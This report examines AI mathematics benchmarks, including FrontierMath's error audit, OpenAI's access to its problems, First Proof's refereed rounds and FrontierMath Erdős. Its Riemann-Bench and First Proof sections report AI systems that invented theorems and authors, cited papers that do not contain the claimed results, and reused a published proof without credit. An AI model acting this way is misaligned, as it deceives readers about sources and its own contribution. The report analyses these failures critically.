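Epoch AI's estimates of the error rate rose steeply. At launch, second reviews of a random sample suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In one sample of 35, according to Epoch AI, reviewers found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. The published rate of one in 20 is close to the rate for wrong answers alone. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the flags, the total was 42%.

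Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. It corrected 12 of the 50 in Tier 4 and removed seven. One of the public sample problems also included a nonsensical formula, as its author has acknowledged, and apparently nobody reported it for about four months. Anyone could read that problem, so it's not surprising that errors survived in the private ones.

These errors make it hard to compare scores from before and after June 2026. If all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the old set would have been 62%. Not every fault was that serious, so the real maximum was probably higher. Still, Google's 48% may have been much closer to the maximum than it appeared, and part of the jump from 48% to 88% within about a month came from better answer keys.

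Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the models' rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore matter more to someone who reads 48% as "AI can do half of this kind of mathematics" than to someone who only wants to know which model is ahead.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

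OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns many of its problems. The arrangement caused controversy because some mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it, and in January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that it had not been clear enough. Before the June revision, OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to the solutions of 237. In Tier 4, it had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20.

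If OpenAI had gained an unfair advantage by training its models on the answers, the models should do better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the held-out ones.

| OpenAI model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the others from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see, the opposite of what cheating would produce. On the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did modestly better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI held. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

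This doesn't entirely settle the matter, because the held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier, which could hide a small benefit from having seen the others. Running another company's model on both groups would show how much they differ in difficulty. OpenAI can also benefit without training on the answers, since a developer who can see what kind of problem is on the test can commission similar ones for training or keep adjusting a model until its score improves.

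The scores of OpenAI's competitors are more reassuring, because they show that other companies can score very high without whatever OpenAI gained from its ownership. Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's access, yet in OpenAI's own table Claude Fable 5 scored 90% on Tier 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%.

### Answers without proofs, and uneven difficulty

Epoch AI's rule against guessable answers stops a model from succeeding by chance, but it doesn't stop a model from answering based on a pattern it hasn't proved. Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the first 1,234,567 odd numbers. A solver could add up a few small cases, get 1, 4, 9 and 16, notice that these are squares, and square 1,234,567 to get 1,524,155,677,489. The answer is correct and couldn't have been guessed at random, but the solver hasn't proved that the pattern always holds.

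In research, guessing a rule from small cases is a good way to find a conjecture, but it doesn't establish that the conjecture is true. For example, if you put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest number of regions you can make inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. For six points it is 31, not the 32 you would get by doubling again. A final-answer question about six points would catch this mistake, but someone who believed the number always doubles would get full marks on a question about five.

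FrontierMath's reviewers look for shortcuts of this kind, but the two guessable problems in the sample of 35 suggest that they missed a few. The models are well equipped to find them because they can run Python as they work, testing many small cases and checking a formula against them. A mathematician would do the same, but would then have to explain why the formula always holds.

Difficulty also varies within a tier, and outsiders can't see by how much. The problem writers and reviewers made separate estimates for how much background a problem needs, how long an expert would take to find the main idea, and how much work remains after that. A problem can therefore be in a high tier because it needs obscure knowledge, even if it's routine for someone who has that knowledge. Language models are trained on a great deal of text, so such a problem may be much easier for them than its tier suggests.

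In OpenAI's early results, o3-mini solved 32% of all the problems and 28% of those in Tier 3, so it did almost as well on the supposedly early-research problems as on the whole set. Epoch AI's own tests of o3-mini found a much steeper drop after Tier 1, and its later runs have also had higher solve rates on the lower tiers, so the tiers do seem to be in the right order on average. But if a model goes from 30% to 60%, the percentage alone doesn't show whether it has learned to solve harder problems or become more careful with the easier half.

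### One attempt and many

Repeated attempts give some information about this. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers run the model n times and count the correct answers, c. If they then picked k of those runs at random, the chance of picking only failures would be the number of ways to choose k runs from the n − c failures, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula:

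pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model tries a problem ten times and succeeds twice. Its pass@1 is 2/10, or 20%. There are C(8, 3) = 56 ways to choose three runs from the eight failures and C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three from all ten, so its pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

A small test could combine this problem with three others. The model solves one of the three in all ten runs and the other two in none. Averaged over the four problems, pass@1 is 30%, pass@3 is 38% and pass@10 is 50%. Extra attempts help only with the problem that the model sometimes solves. If the model cannot solve the last two, the score will stay at 50% however many times it tries.

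Burnham looked for such a ceiling in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). He did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and counted how many it solved at least once.

| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 85 | 101 | 114 | 123 | 130 | 134 |
| Share of 290 | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

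Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer solved problems than the one before, and Burnham guessed that the share solved would never reach 50%. He then chose ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times, but it didn't solve any of them.

Burnham also pooled all of Epoch AI's runs of every model. Together they had solved 165 of the problems, or 57%. More than one group of runs had solved most of these, so models from different companies seemed to have similar strengths. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model did and was the only one that could search the web. Using some generous assumptions about further runs, Burnham estimated that the models of October 2025 could solve at most 70% of the problems.

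Errors in the problems may have lowered this ceiling. Burnham allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, and the audit eight months later found them in more than four times as many. Some of the problems that no model had solved may have had a wrong answer on file, so a correct answer would have been marked wrong however many times a model tried. In June 2026 Fable 5 got 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. Its gain over the old ceiling came partly from new ability and partly from corrected marking, and the published scores don't show how much came from each.

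Tier 4 provides a cleaner example of Burnham's distinction. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run in January 2026, all models together had solved 13 of the 48 private problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a record 15, six more than the previous best single run, but earlier models had already solved all but four of them.

People also score better when their attempts are combined. Epoch AI gave eight teams of strong students and experts at MIT four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved about 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. Comparing a single human team with the best of many AI runs would be unfair to the humans, as Riehl said of the olympiad.

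Pass@k is a reasonable guide to what a patient user could get on research problems where attempts are easy to check, but pass@1 is closer for the rest. FrontierMath's script can find the right answer among 32 attempts without human effort. A mathematician who receives 32 proposed proofs of an open problem has to read them, unless the proofs are in Lean or the answer is an object that a computer can test. If the model chooses its own best attempt, the result depends on how well it can judge its own work, and most models in the BrokenArXiv test were bad at recognising when they had no proof.

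### Riemann-Bench

In April 2026, Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, published a harder test called Riemann-Bench. Its 25 private problems come from the research of professors, graduate students and olympiad medallists with doctorates, who often needed weeks to solve them. Two other experts had to solve each problem without seeing the author's solution, a stricter check than FrontierMath's original review.

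Garre and colleagues at Surge AI ran seven models 100 times on each problem, with coding tools, search and no limit on reasoning length. Pass@1 scores ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A score of 6% means about 150 correct answers in 2,500 attempts. A model could reach that score by solving one problem every time and another half the time, or by having a small chance of solving each one, which would be a quite different ability.

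One reported failure involved a problem about classifying certain algebraic objects built from infinite series, which an expert thought would take 40 to 50 hours. The model replaced the theory in the question with another that didn't apply. It then cited a nonexistent classification theorem by an invented author and used it to calculate an answer of 2^299. The response looked like a solution, with a framework, a theorem and a calculation, but in this case checking the final answer was enough to show that it was wrong.

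Garre and colleagues conclude that research-level mathematics is largely beyond current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 6% on Riemann-Bench, but they scored 66% and 58% on the short-answer research questions in the table above. Those questions come from the abstracts of recent papers, whereas for Riemann-Bench, Surge AI asked for problems that had taken their authors weeks. Both sets are described as "research-level", so the label evidently covers a wide range of difficulty.

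Surge AI also has a commercial interest in tests that current models fail, since such failures suggest that developers need more expert data. That interest isn't a reason to think the scores are wrong, but outsiders can't check how difficult the problems are because they are private.

The scores also date from just before a rapid improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on Riemann-Bench and, early in 2026, less than 10% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. By June, The Decoder was reporting that Fable 5, from the same company, had scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. Newer models have since replaced all seven that Surge AI tested, so its April results are weak evidence of what current systems would score.

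## Proofs of unpublished research problems, graded by experts

To test proofs at research level, organisers need problems that somebody has already solved, so that experts can judge the attempts, but whose solutions no model has seen. Mathematicians regularly have such problems, because months can pass between proving a lemma and publishing the paper it belongs to. First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, collects problems during that gap. By October 2026 it had run three rounds of ten problems each.

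### The first round

In February 2026, Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research, in fields from numerical linear algebra to symplectic geometry. They posted encrypted answers at the same time and released the answers on 13 February. One question asked whether every network contains a fairly large set of points whose links to one another make up only a small part of the network, in a precise algebraic sense. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger works, and many weren't important enough to publish on their own. The mathematicians kept each proof to about five pages because of technical limits of the AI systems publicly available at the time.

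The test's creators tried roughly 20 questions on the best public models before choosing ten, partly to find the limit of what the models could solve. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten final questions, but experts judged only two correct.

Anyone could then try the questions with any system. OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February and estimated that at least five were probably correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later raised that number to six. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. Google DeepMind made a similar claim for Aletheia, its system for mathematical research.

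It was hard to tell how much of this work the AI had done. First Proof called for proofs with no human mathematical ideas, not even help in isolating the core of a problem. According to The Sociable, OpenAI's models had worked alongside mathematicians who knew the relevant fields. Pachocki described the work as a one-week "side-sprint", done mostly with a model still in training, and admitted that the method left a lot to be desired. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge how much of such work was human and how much was AI.

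In the first round, public models solved about two of the ten problems, and the companies' internal efforts solved about six. Better models could explain the difference, but so could more attempts or human help. Abouzaid and colleagues had written that the ten questions shouldn't count as a benchmark, because there were too few of them and they came without a grading scheme.

### The second round

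For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited the 30 referees. They asked contributors for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors had to keep their problems away from AI systems, apart from one controlled test, and agree not to work for AI companies until the end of September. The contributors stated in writing, in advance, how new and difficult the proof was. An independent expert checked each human solution before the AI systems saw the problem.

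In the controlled test, contributors gave their problems to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit and no data retention. Two problems were dropped because the models found earlier results that largely settled them. None of the models solved any of the ten problems the organisers eventually used.

Four systems then had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem. Three were university harnesses, and the fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a short prompt. The results and costs below come from the report by Abouzaid and colleagues.

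| System | Developer | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 (estimated) |

UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as the plain model but cost about 41 times as much. Princeton's team reported technical faults that corrupted parts of its run, so its score may be too low.

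Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported the best result as "six or seven". The referees passed six of ProofCouncil's solutions. ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because repeated OpenAI server errors used up the time the harness allowed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil's main model, produced an essentially flawless proof of that problem, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed a seventh. This figure is easy to confuse with the number of problems that at least one of the four systems solved, which was also seven.

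ProofCouncil's six passes cost $1,240 in total, while the three problems it attempted and failed cost $1,945. The harness kept working when it was stuck, but the extra work didn't produce a passing proof for any of these three problems.

No mathematicians took the test, although Nature reported that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. The contributors had collectively solved all ten problems because the organisers chose only problems that somebody had solved, but few if any of them could have solved all ten individually. A fairer comparison would use the time each problem took the people who solved it. Six of the contributors' statements include an estimate of this.

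| Problem | Human time, by the contributors' estimate | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random differential equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
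| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

All four systems solved the problem that took humans the least time, but for the other problems, the estimates of human time poorly predicted which ones AI would solve. Two systems solved Problem 6, which took two mathematicians months, but no system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which took Larry Guth the equivalent of a few full days. This is partly because the months spent on Problem 6 included earlier attempts at a larger conjecture, during which the contributors discovered what they could prove, whereas the AI systems were given that statement at the start.

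Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled something in the literature. Problem 5 was an exception. Three specialists judged ProofCouncil's proof correct and novel, and one of its intermediate results was stronger than the corresponding result in the human proof.

### One problem and four attempts

Problem 3 is the easiest to explain. Each coin in a set lands heads with probability p and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When all the coins are tossed, the total weight of those that land heads is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which the chance of getting at least this average is p or more, whatever the weights.

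Small examples rule out some values of p. If p is 0.6 and there are two coins of weight 1/2, the total reaches 0.6 only when both land heads, which happens with probability 0.36. If p is 0.4 and there are three coins of weight 1/3, the total reaches 0.4 only when at least two land heads, which happens with probability 0.352. The two-coin example rules out every p between 1/2 and 1, and the three-coin example rules out every p between 1/3 and 1/2.

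Other values of p also work, such as 1/5. Instead of tossing the coins, we can give each one to one of five people at random. Any one person receives each coin with probability 1/5, so that person's share behaves like the set of coins that land heads. The weights add up to 1, so somebody must hold at least 1/5 of the total. All five people have the same chance of holding that much, so each person's chance must be at least 1/5. The same argument works for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but not for a value such as 0.3.

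The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, noticed a connection to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old. The conjecture is that if n numbers add up to zero or more, and n is at least 4k, then at least a certain number of the groups of k numbers also add up to zero or more. Alexey Pokrovskiy had proved a weaker version, which was enough to settle the coin problem for every p up to 10^-46. The contributors suspected that covering every value up to 1/3 might be as hard as proving the whole conjecture. They considered the connection their main contribution and described it as a nice note more than a fundamental breakthrough.

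ProofCouncil ruled out the same ranges as the two examples above, and proved that the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on work. It also proved that 2/7, 2/8, 2/9 and so on work, which seems to be a new result. Its main tool was a case of the old conjecture, after a trivial change of scale. ProofCouncil missed this connection, and so missed Pokrovskiy's theorem, with which it could have covered all the very small values too. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the solution passed.

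UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both submitted what looked like a complete answer, that every value up to 1/3 works. Each relied on two lemmas and cited papers that don't seem to contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. A slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a version of another open conjecture, probably at least as hard as the first. Princeton's harness proved the cases 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on with a published argument that it didn't cite. It then claimed that no other values above 0 work, which ProofCouncil's result for 2/7 disproves.

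Someone reading only the conclusions would have wrongly preferred the two complete-looking answers over ProofCouncil's partial one. The example also shows that a pass in First Proof doesn't always mean a full solution. Nobody, including the people who set this problem, knows the full answer to it.

### The third round

The third round took place in October 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) gave each system 24 hours without human input. Thirty reviewers then met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymous solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems and their models. The scores for Siege and MerLean come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reproduces the official results.

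| System | Developer | Main model | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Academic and independent team | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Reviewers scored each solution between −1 and 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. A missing solution scored 0, so submitting a bad proof could lower a system's total. If every solution scored either 1 or −1, submitting one would raise the expected total only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. Its success rate on the problems it answered (60%) was no better than GPT-6 Astra's on all ten (70%), although the comparison is weak with so few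 problems.

The plain model cost $36 for all ten problems, or about $5 per correct solution. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct solution. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing power may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics if the better results stay this expensive. But both costs had fallen since June, when the plain model's run cost $117 and ProofCouncil's cost about $3,200.

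A harness doesn't always improve a model's results. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra with another recent OpenAI model and solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone. Humanize cost about $2,000, and all its solutions contained major errors. Reviewers thought Humanize was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, and the gap was wider than the one Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks.

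First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second round in June. This comparison credits ProofCouncil with seven problems in the second round, including the one lost to server errors. Going by the referees' decisions, it improved by three. The problems were different in each round, so some of the change could come from an easier set. The longer page limit suggests that the third set wasn't easier, but long proofs aren't always harder to find than short ones.

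### Writing and citations

In both refereed rounds, a correct proof could earn full or nearly full credit even if no journal would have accepted it. The second round's rules stated that referees should never grade a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations. The third round gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution.

Problem 2 in June showed why attribution needs its own score. Richard Schwartz had proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to be twisted and joined into a Möbius band. For First Proof, he posed a variant with a different kind of surface so that nobody could just quote his theorem. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. ProofCouncil's proof followed the paper line by line in places and reused its labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues note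 that people would have called this plagiarism if a human had submitted it. UCLA's harness cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's, and one referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called the omission "pretty shocking".

Adapting a known proof to a new setting is useful, ordinary research. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his solution could do it fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years. But without the citation, a reader could easily mistake the proof for an original discovery and greatly overestimate the system's ability.

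Some bad citations were also mathematical errors. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, the model cited a real result but claimed that a property held everywhere, when the result established it only *almost* everywhere. According to the report on the round, a non-expert would have trouble spotting this mistake.

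By October citations had improved, but reviewers judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing was worse, and even ProofCouncil, the best system in the test, received negative average scores for exposition on about a third of its solutions, according to First Proof. Referees in the second round had complained that some proofs used undefined terms and never gave the main idea. One said that a correct solution to Problem 6 had the "conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

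All this makes the proofs slow to check. A mathematician may need days to confirm that a proof is correct, even if it cost $5 to produce. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project with Rachel Ward, told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the second round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

Grading by AI would save that time, but experts can't yet rely on it. The UCLA group behind the Moonshot harness has built a successor called Ansatz. Jiang and colleagues report that Ansatz solved nine of the ten problems in each of the last two rounds, as judged by its own AI verifier. On the coin problem from June, it produced 4,102 intermediate results but only a partial answer, which they counted as a tenth pass. No expert has graded its solutions to the October problems. The group ran Ansatz on the June problems in September, three months after the answers became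 public, but with web access turned off.

In a related trial by the same group, the AI agents that wrote the intermediate results also reviewed them, and rejected only 3 of 831. A separate AI reviewer then examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, and the group had to withdraw one problem it had marked as solved. The 206 weren't a random sample, so the error rate among all the accepted results may be different. But the trial shows how much a score can depend on who grades the work.

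### What ten problems can show

Even with perfect marking, a score out of ten is a rough measurement. Suppose a system has a fixed probability p of solving any problem of this kind, and success on one problem doesn't affect the others. The probability that it solves exactly k out of n is then

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) counts the possible choices of k problems, as in the formula for pass@k. A system that solves half of all such problems in the long run would solve seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's score of seven therefore can't rule out a true success rate of 50%.

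The exact binomial interval collects all the success rates that the score can't rule out. For a 95% interval, a value of p is too low if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of a score at least as high as the one observed. It is too high if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of a score at least as low. For ProofCouncil's nine out of ten, the lower limit is the solution of

p^10 + 10 × p^9 × (1 − p) = 0.025

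because a system can score nine or more either by solving all ten problems or by missing any one of them. The solution is about 0.555. At the upper limit, the chance of scoring nine or less is 2.5%, so 1 − p^10 = 0.025 and p is about 0.997. ProofCouncil's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten gives an interval of about 35% to 93%. OpenAI's model in June solved five, which gives 19% to 81%, so the improvement from five to seven could easily be luck. Humanize solved none, which gives 0% to 31%. That interval doesn't overlap with those of the top two systems, so ten problems are enough to show that Humanize is worse than they are at this task.

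This round's results aren't enough to show that ProofCouncil is better than GPT-6 Astra, the model it mainly relies on. Both systems attempted the same problems, so the comparison depends on the four that only one of them solved. ProofCouncil solved three of these, and GPT-6 Astra solved one, a problem about boundaries in geometry. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 10 times in 16. Other evidence may favour ProofCouncil.

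More problems would narrow the intervals, though slowly. A system that solved 70 out of 100 would have an interval from about 60% to 79%. First Proof would need ten rounds of ten problems to reach 100, and the models would change in the meantime.

The interval also accounts only for chance in which problems appear and which attempts succeed, not for mistakes by referees. It is calculated as if the ten problems were a random sample from a larger collection, but the organisers chose them to balance fields, places and levels of difficulty.

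### IMProofBench

A private test can reuse its problems, so it can compare models over a longer period. IMProofBench contains research-level problems that ask for a proof, along with smaller questions that can be graded automatically. Human experts still have to check the full proofs, according to a survey of related tests by Abouzaid and colleagues. GPT-5.4 reportedly solved 49% of the problems completely. People from the IMProofBench project also built ProofCouncil.

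The design lets researchers see how often a model gets a problem's short answers right but fails to prove the result. The problems are private, like most of FrontierMath's. First Proof publishes its problems, solutions, referee reports and logs, so anyone can examine a disputed grade, but it can use each problem only once.

The 49% also isn't directly comparable with a First Proof score, because the two projects chose their problems differently. First Proof's second round deliberately used problems that several public models had failed to solve.

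### The choice of problems

The selection process made First Proof's problems harder than a random sample of research lemmas, because the organisers wanted problems that standard methods couldn't solve and tested candidates on existing models first. A mathematician who gave these systems every lemma from a week's work, including the routine ones, might well see a higher success rate.

In other respects the problems are easier than those a researcher faces. Each has a complete and fairly short proof, with rare exceptions such as the coin problem, so a solver can expect not to need a new theory. The statements are precise because experts wrote them, and other experts checked the solutions. By contrast, a model could exploit loose wording in the random sample that Jenne and colleagues took from recent papers.

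Four of the ten problems in June also stated what to prove, so the system didn't have to decide whether the statement was true. On the open-ended problems, Princeton's harness twice tried to prove the wrong answer, including on Problem 8, which none of the four systems passed. The contributors of Problem 8 had estimated a 40–50% chance that an advanced AI system would give a clear and correct proof of the hardest step.

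Problem 7, which all four systems solved, shows how much of the research can be done before a lemma becomes a test question. Sucharit Sarkar and his colleagues had invented a new geometric object built from ways of pairing up the letters of a word, and the problem asked whether it could always shrink to a point. They spent two or three hours trying to prove part of this before they looked for a counterexample and immediately found one. Sarkar considered the novelty to be the definition, which the AI systems were given in the question, and thought anyone who understood it could work out the object's properties fairly easily.

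## Open problems attempted under fixed conditions

First Proof's organisers chose problems that somebody had already solved, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI can solve open problems. AI companies have announced many solutions to open problems, but they rarely report how many they tried. Ten announced solutions could come from a system that tried 20 problems and solved half of them, or from one that tried 2,000 and solved one in 200.

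Researchers can avoid this by fixing a list of open problems before they run any model, giving every model the same budget for each problem, and reporting failures as well as successes. They can then calculate a success rate and a cost per solution. Epoch AI describes such a list as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom used to criticise people who treated his catalogue of Erdős problems as a benchmark, because the problems vary widely in difficulty and importance. For FrontierMath Erdős, he chose from the 652 problems that were still open, picking only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. According to Epoch AI, he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026.

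Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the selection reflects Bloom's taste. Seven of the 68 statements concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. The statements come from only 65 problems. The question of how many colours the plane needs appears three times, once for each possible answer, because a model has to prove or disprove a definite statement.

Each model had one attempt at each statement, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without human help or internet access, but it had Lean, Python, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 statements. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

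One of Astra's solutions disproved a conjecture about infinite networks, and took 15 hours and cost $218. The other took 16 hours and cost $247. It concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of n positive whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster, and Astra found one. In its strongest version of the result, the number of primes grows at least as fast as the square root of n. For a million numbers, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

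Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 2.9%, with an exact binomial interval, calculated as for First Proof, of about 0.4% to 10%. The interval for a model that solved none is 0% to about 5%, so the scores alone don't show that Astra is better than the others. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence that it is. Astra solved its two problems in all ten of its attempts at them, and each attempt cost less than $300, although the set-up varied. The other four models made eight attempts at the same two problems and failed every time.

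At the time of Astra's run, OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405. The correction is reasonable, since an attempt that fails with $550 would almost certainly have failed with $300.

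### The cost of a solution

The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of the two problems Astra solved, with every failed attempt capped at $300. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts using Astra with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, at a computing cost of more than $220,000.

| What the total includes | Total cost | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
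|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark run, with each attempt capped at $300 | About $20,000 | 2 | About $10,000 |
| All attempts, including failures and repeats | Over $220,000 | 5 | Over $44,000 |
| Only the cheapest successful attempt at each problem | $1,586 | 5 | $317 |

The last row gives the cost per problem that a reader might infer from an announcement that mentioned only the successes. It is less than a hundredth of the cost per problem with the failures included. Most of the money was spent on problems that Astra never solved. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of these problems.

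Each of Astra's solutions to the three additional problems cost at least $300, and it solved two of them in only one of three attempts. The $300 limit therefore lowered Astra's benchmark score, but given the 172 failures, a limit a few times higher probably wouldn't have raised it much.

The oldest of the three problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The task is to choose n positive whole numbers, with the largest as small as possible, so that no two different groups have the same total. Powers of 2 work, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best construction before Astra's got down to about 22% of 2^n. Astra proved that the largest number can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2^n if n is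 large enough, so the conjecture is false.

Another problem was the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, about how many links a network needs before it must contain every tree-shaped network of a given size. Mathematicians had proved many special cases. Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's full proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Bloom had chosen problems he expected to need important new ideas, but had also warned that a few might have simple solutions everyone had missed. Specialists will need time to decide how much in the five solutions is new.

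### Seventeen solved problems

Epoch AI's benchmark page lists the 17 problems that people and AI systems had solved by 29 October 2026. Epoch AI's own attempts had solved five by the start of September, so the other 12 solutions came in the following two months. According to the page, OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs solved many of the problems at once, so at most 12 of them could have been first solved in that release.

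The 25% figure (17 out of 68) isn't comparable with Astra's 3%. Astra's score is for one model with one attempt and $300 per problem. The 25% combines the successes of everyone who tried, including any humans working without AI, and nobody knows how many attempts they made or how much they spent. It resembles a pass@k score with an unknown k and a mix of solvers. Even for Astra alone, counting every problem it ever solved raises the score from 3% to 7%.

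The 25% is still informative because Bloom had fixed the list in August, so nobody could later swap the hard problems for easier ones. In September, readers could correctly take Astra's 3% as the chance that AI would solve such a problem on a small budget, but they would have been badly wrong to use it to forecast how many of the 68 would still be unsolved at the end of autumn.

### Problems with checkable answers

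The answer to each problem in Epoch AI's other list of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, is an object or an algorithm. A program written for that problem checks the answer, which doesn't have to be in Lean. One task was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians knew of such grids for every multiple of 4 up to 664, but not for 668. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly, because it only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows.

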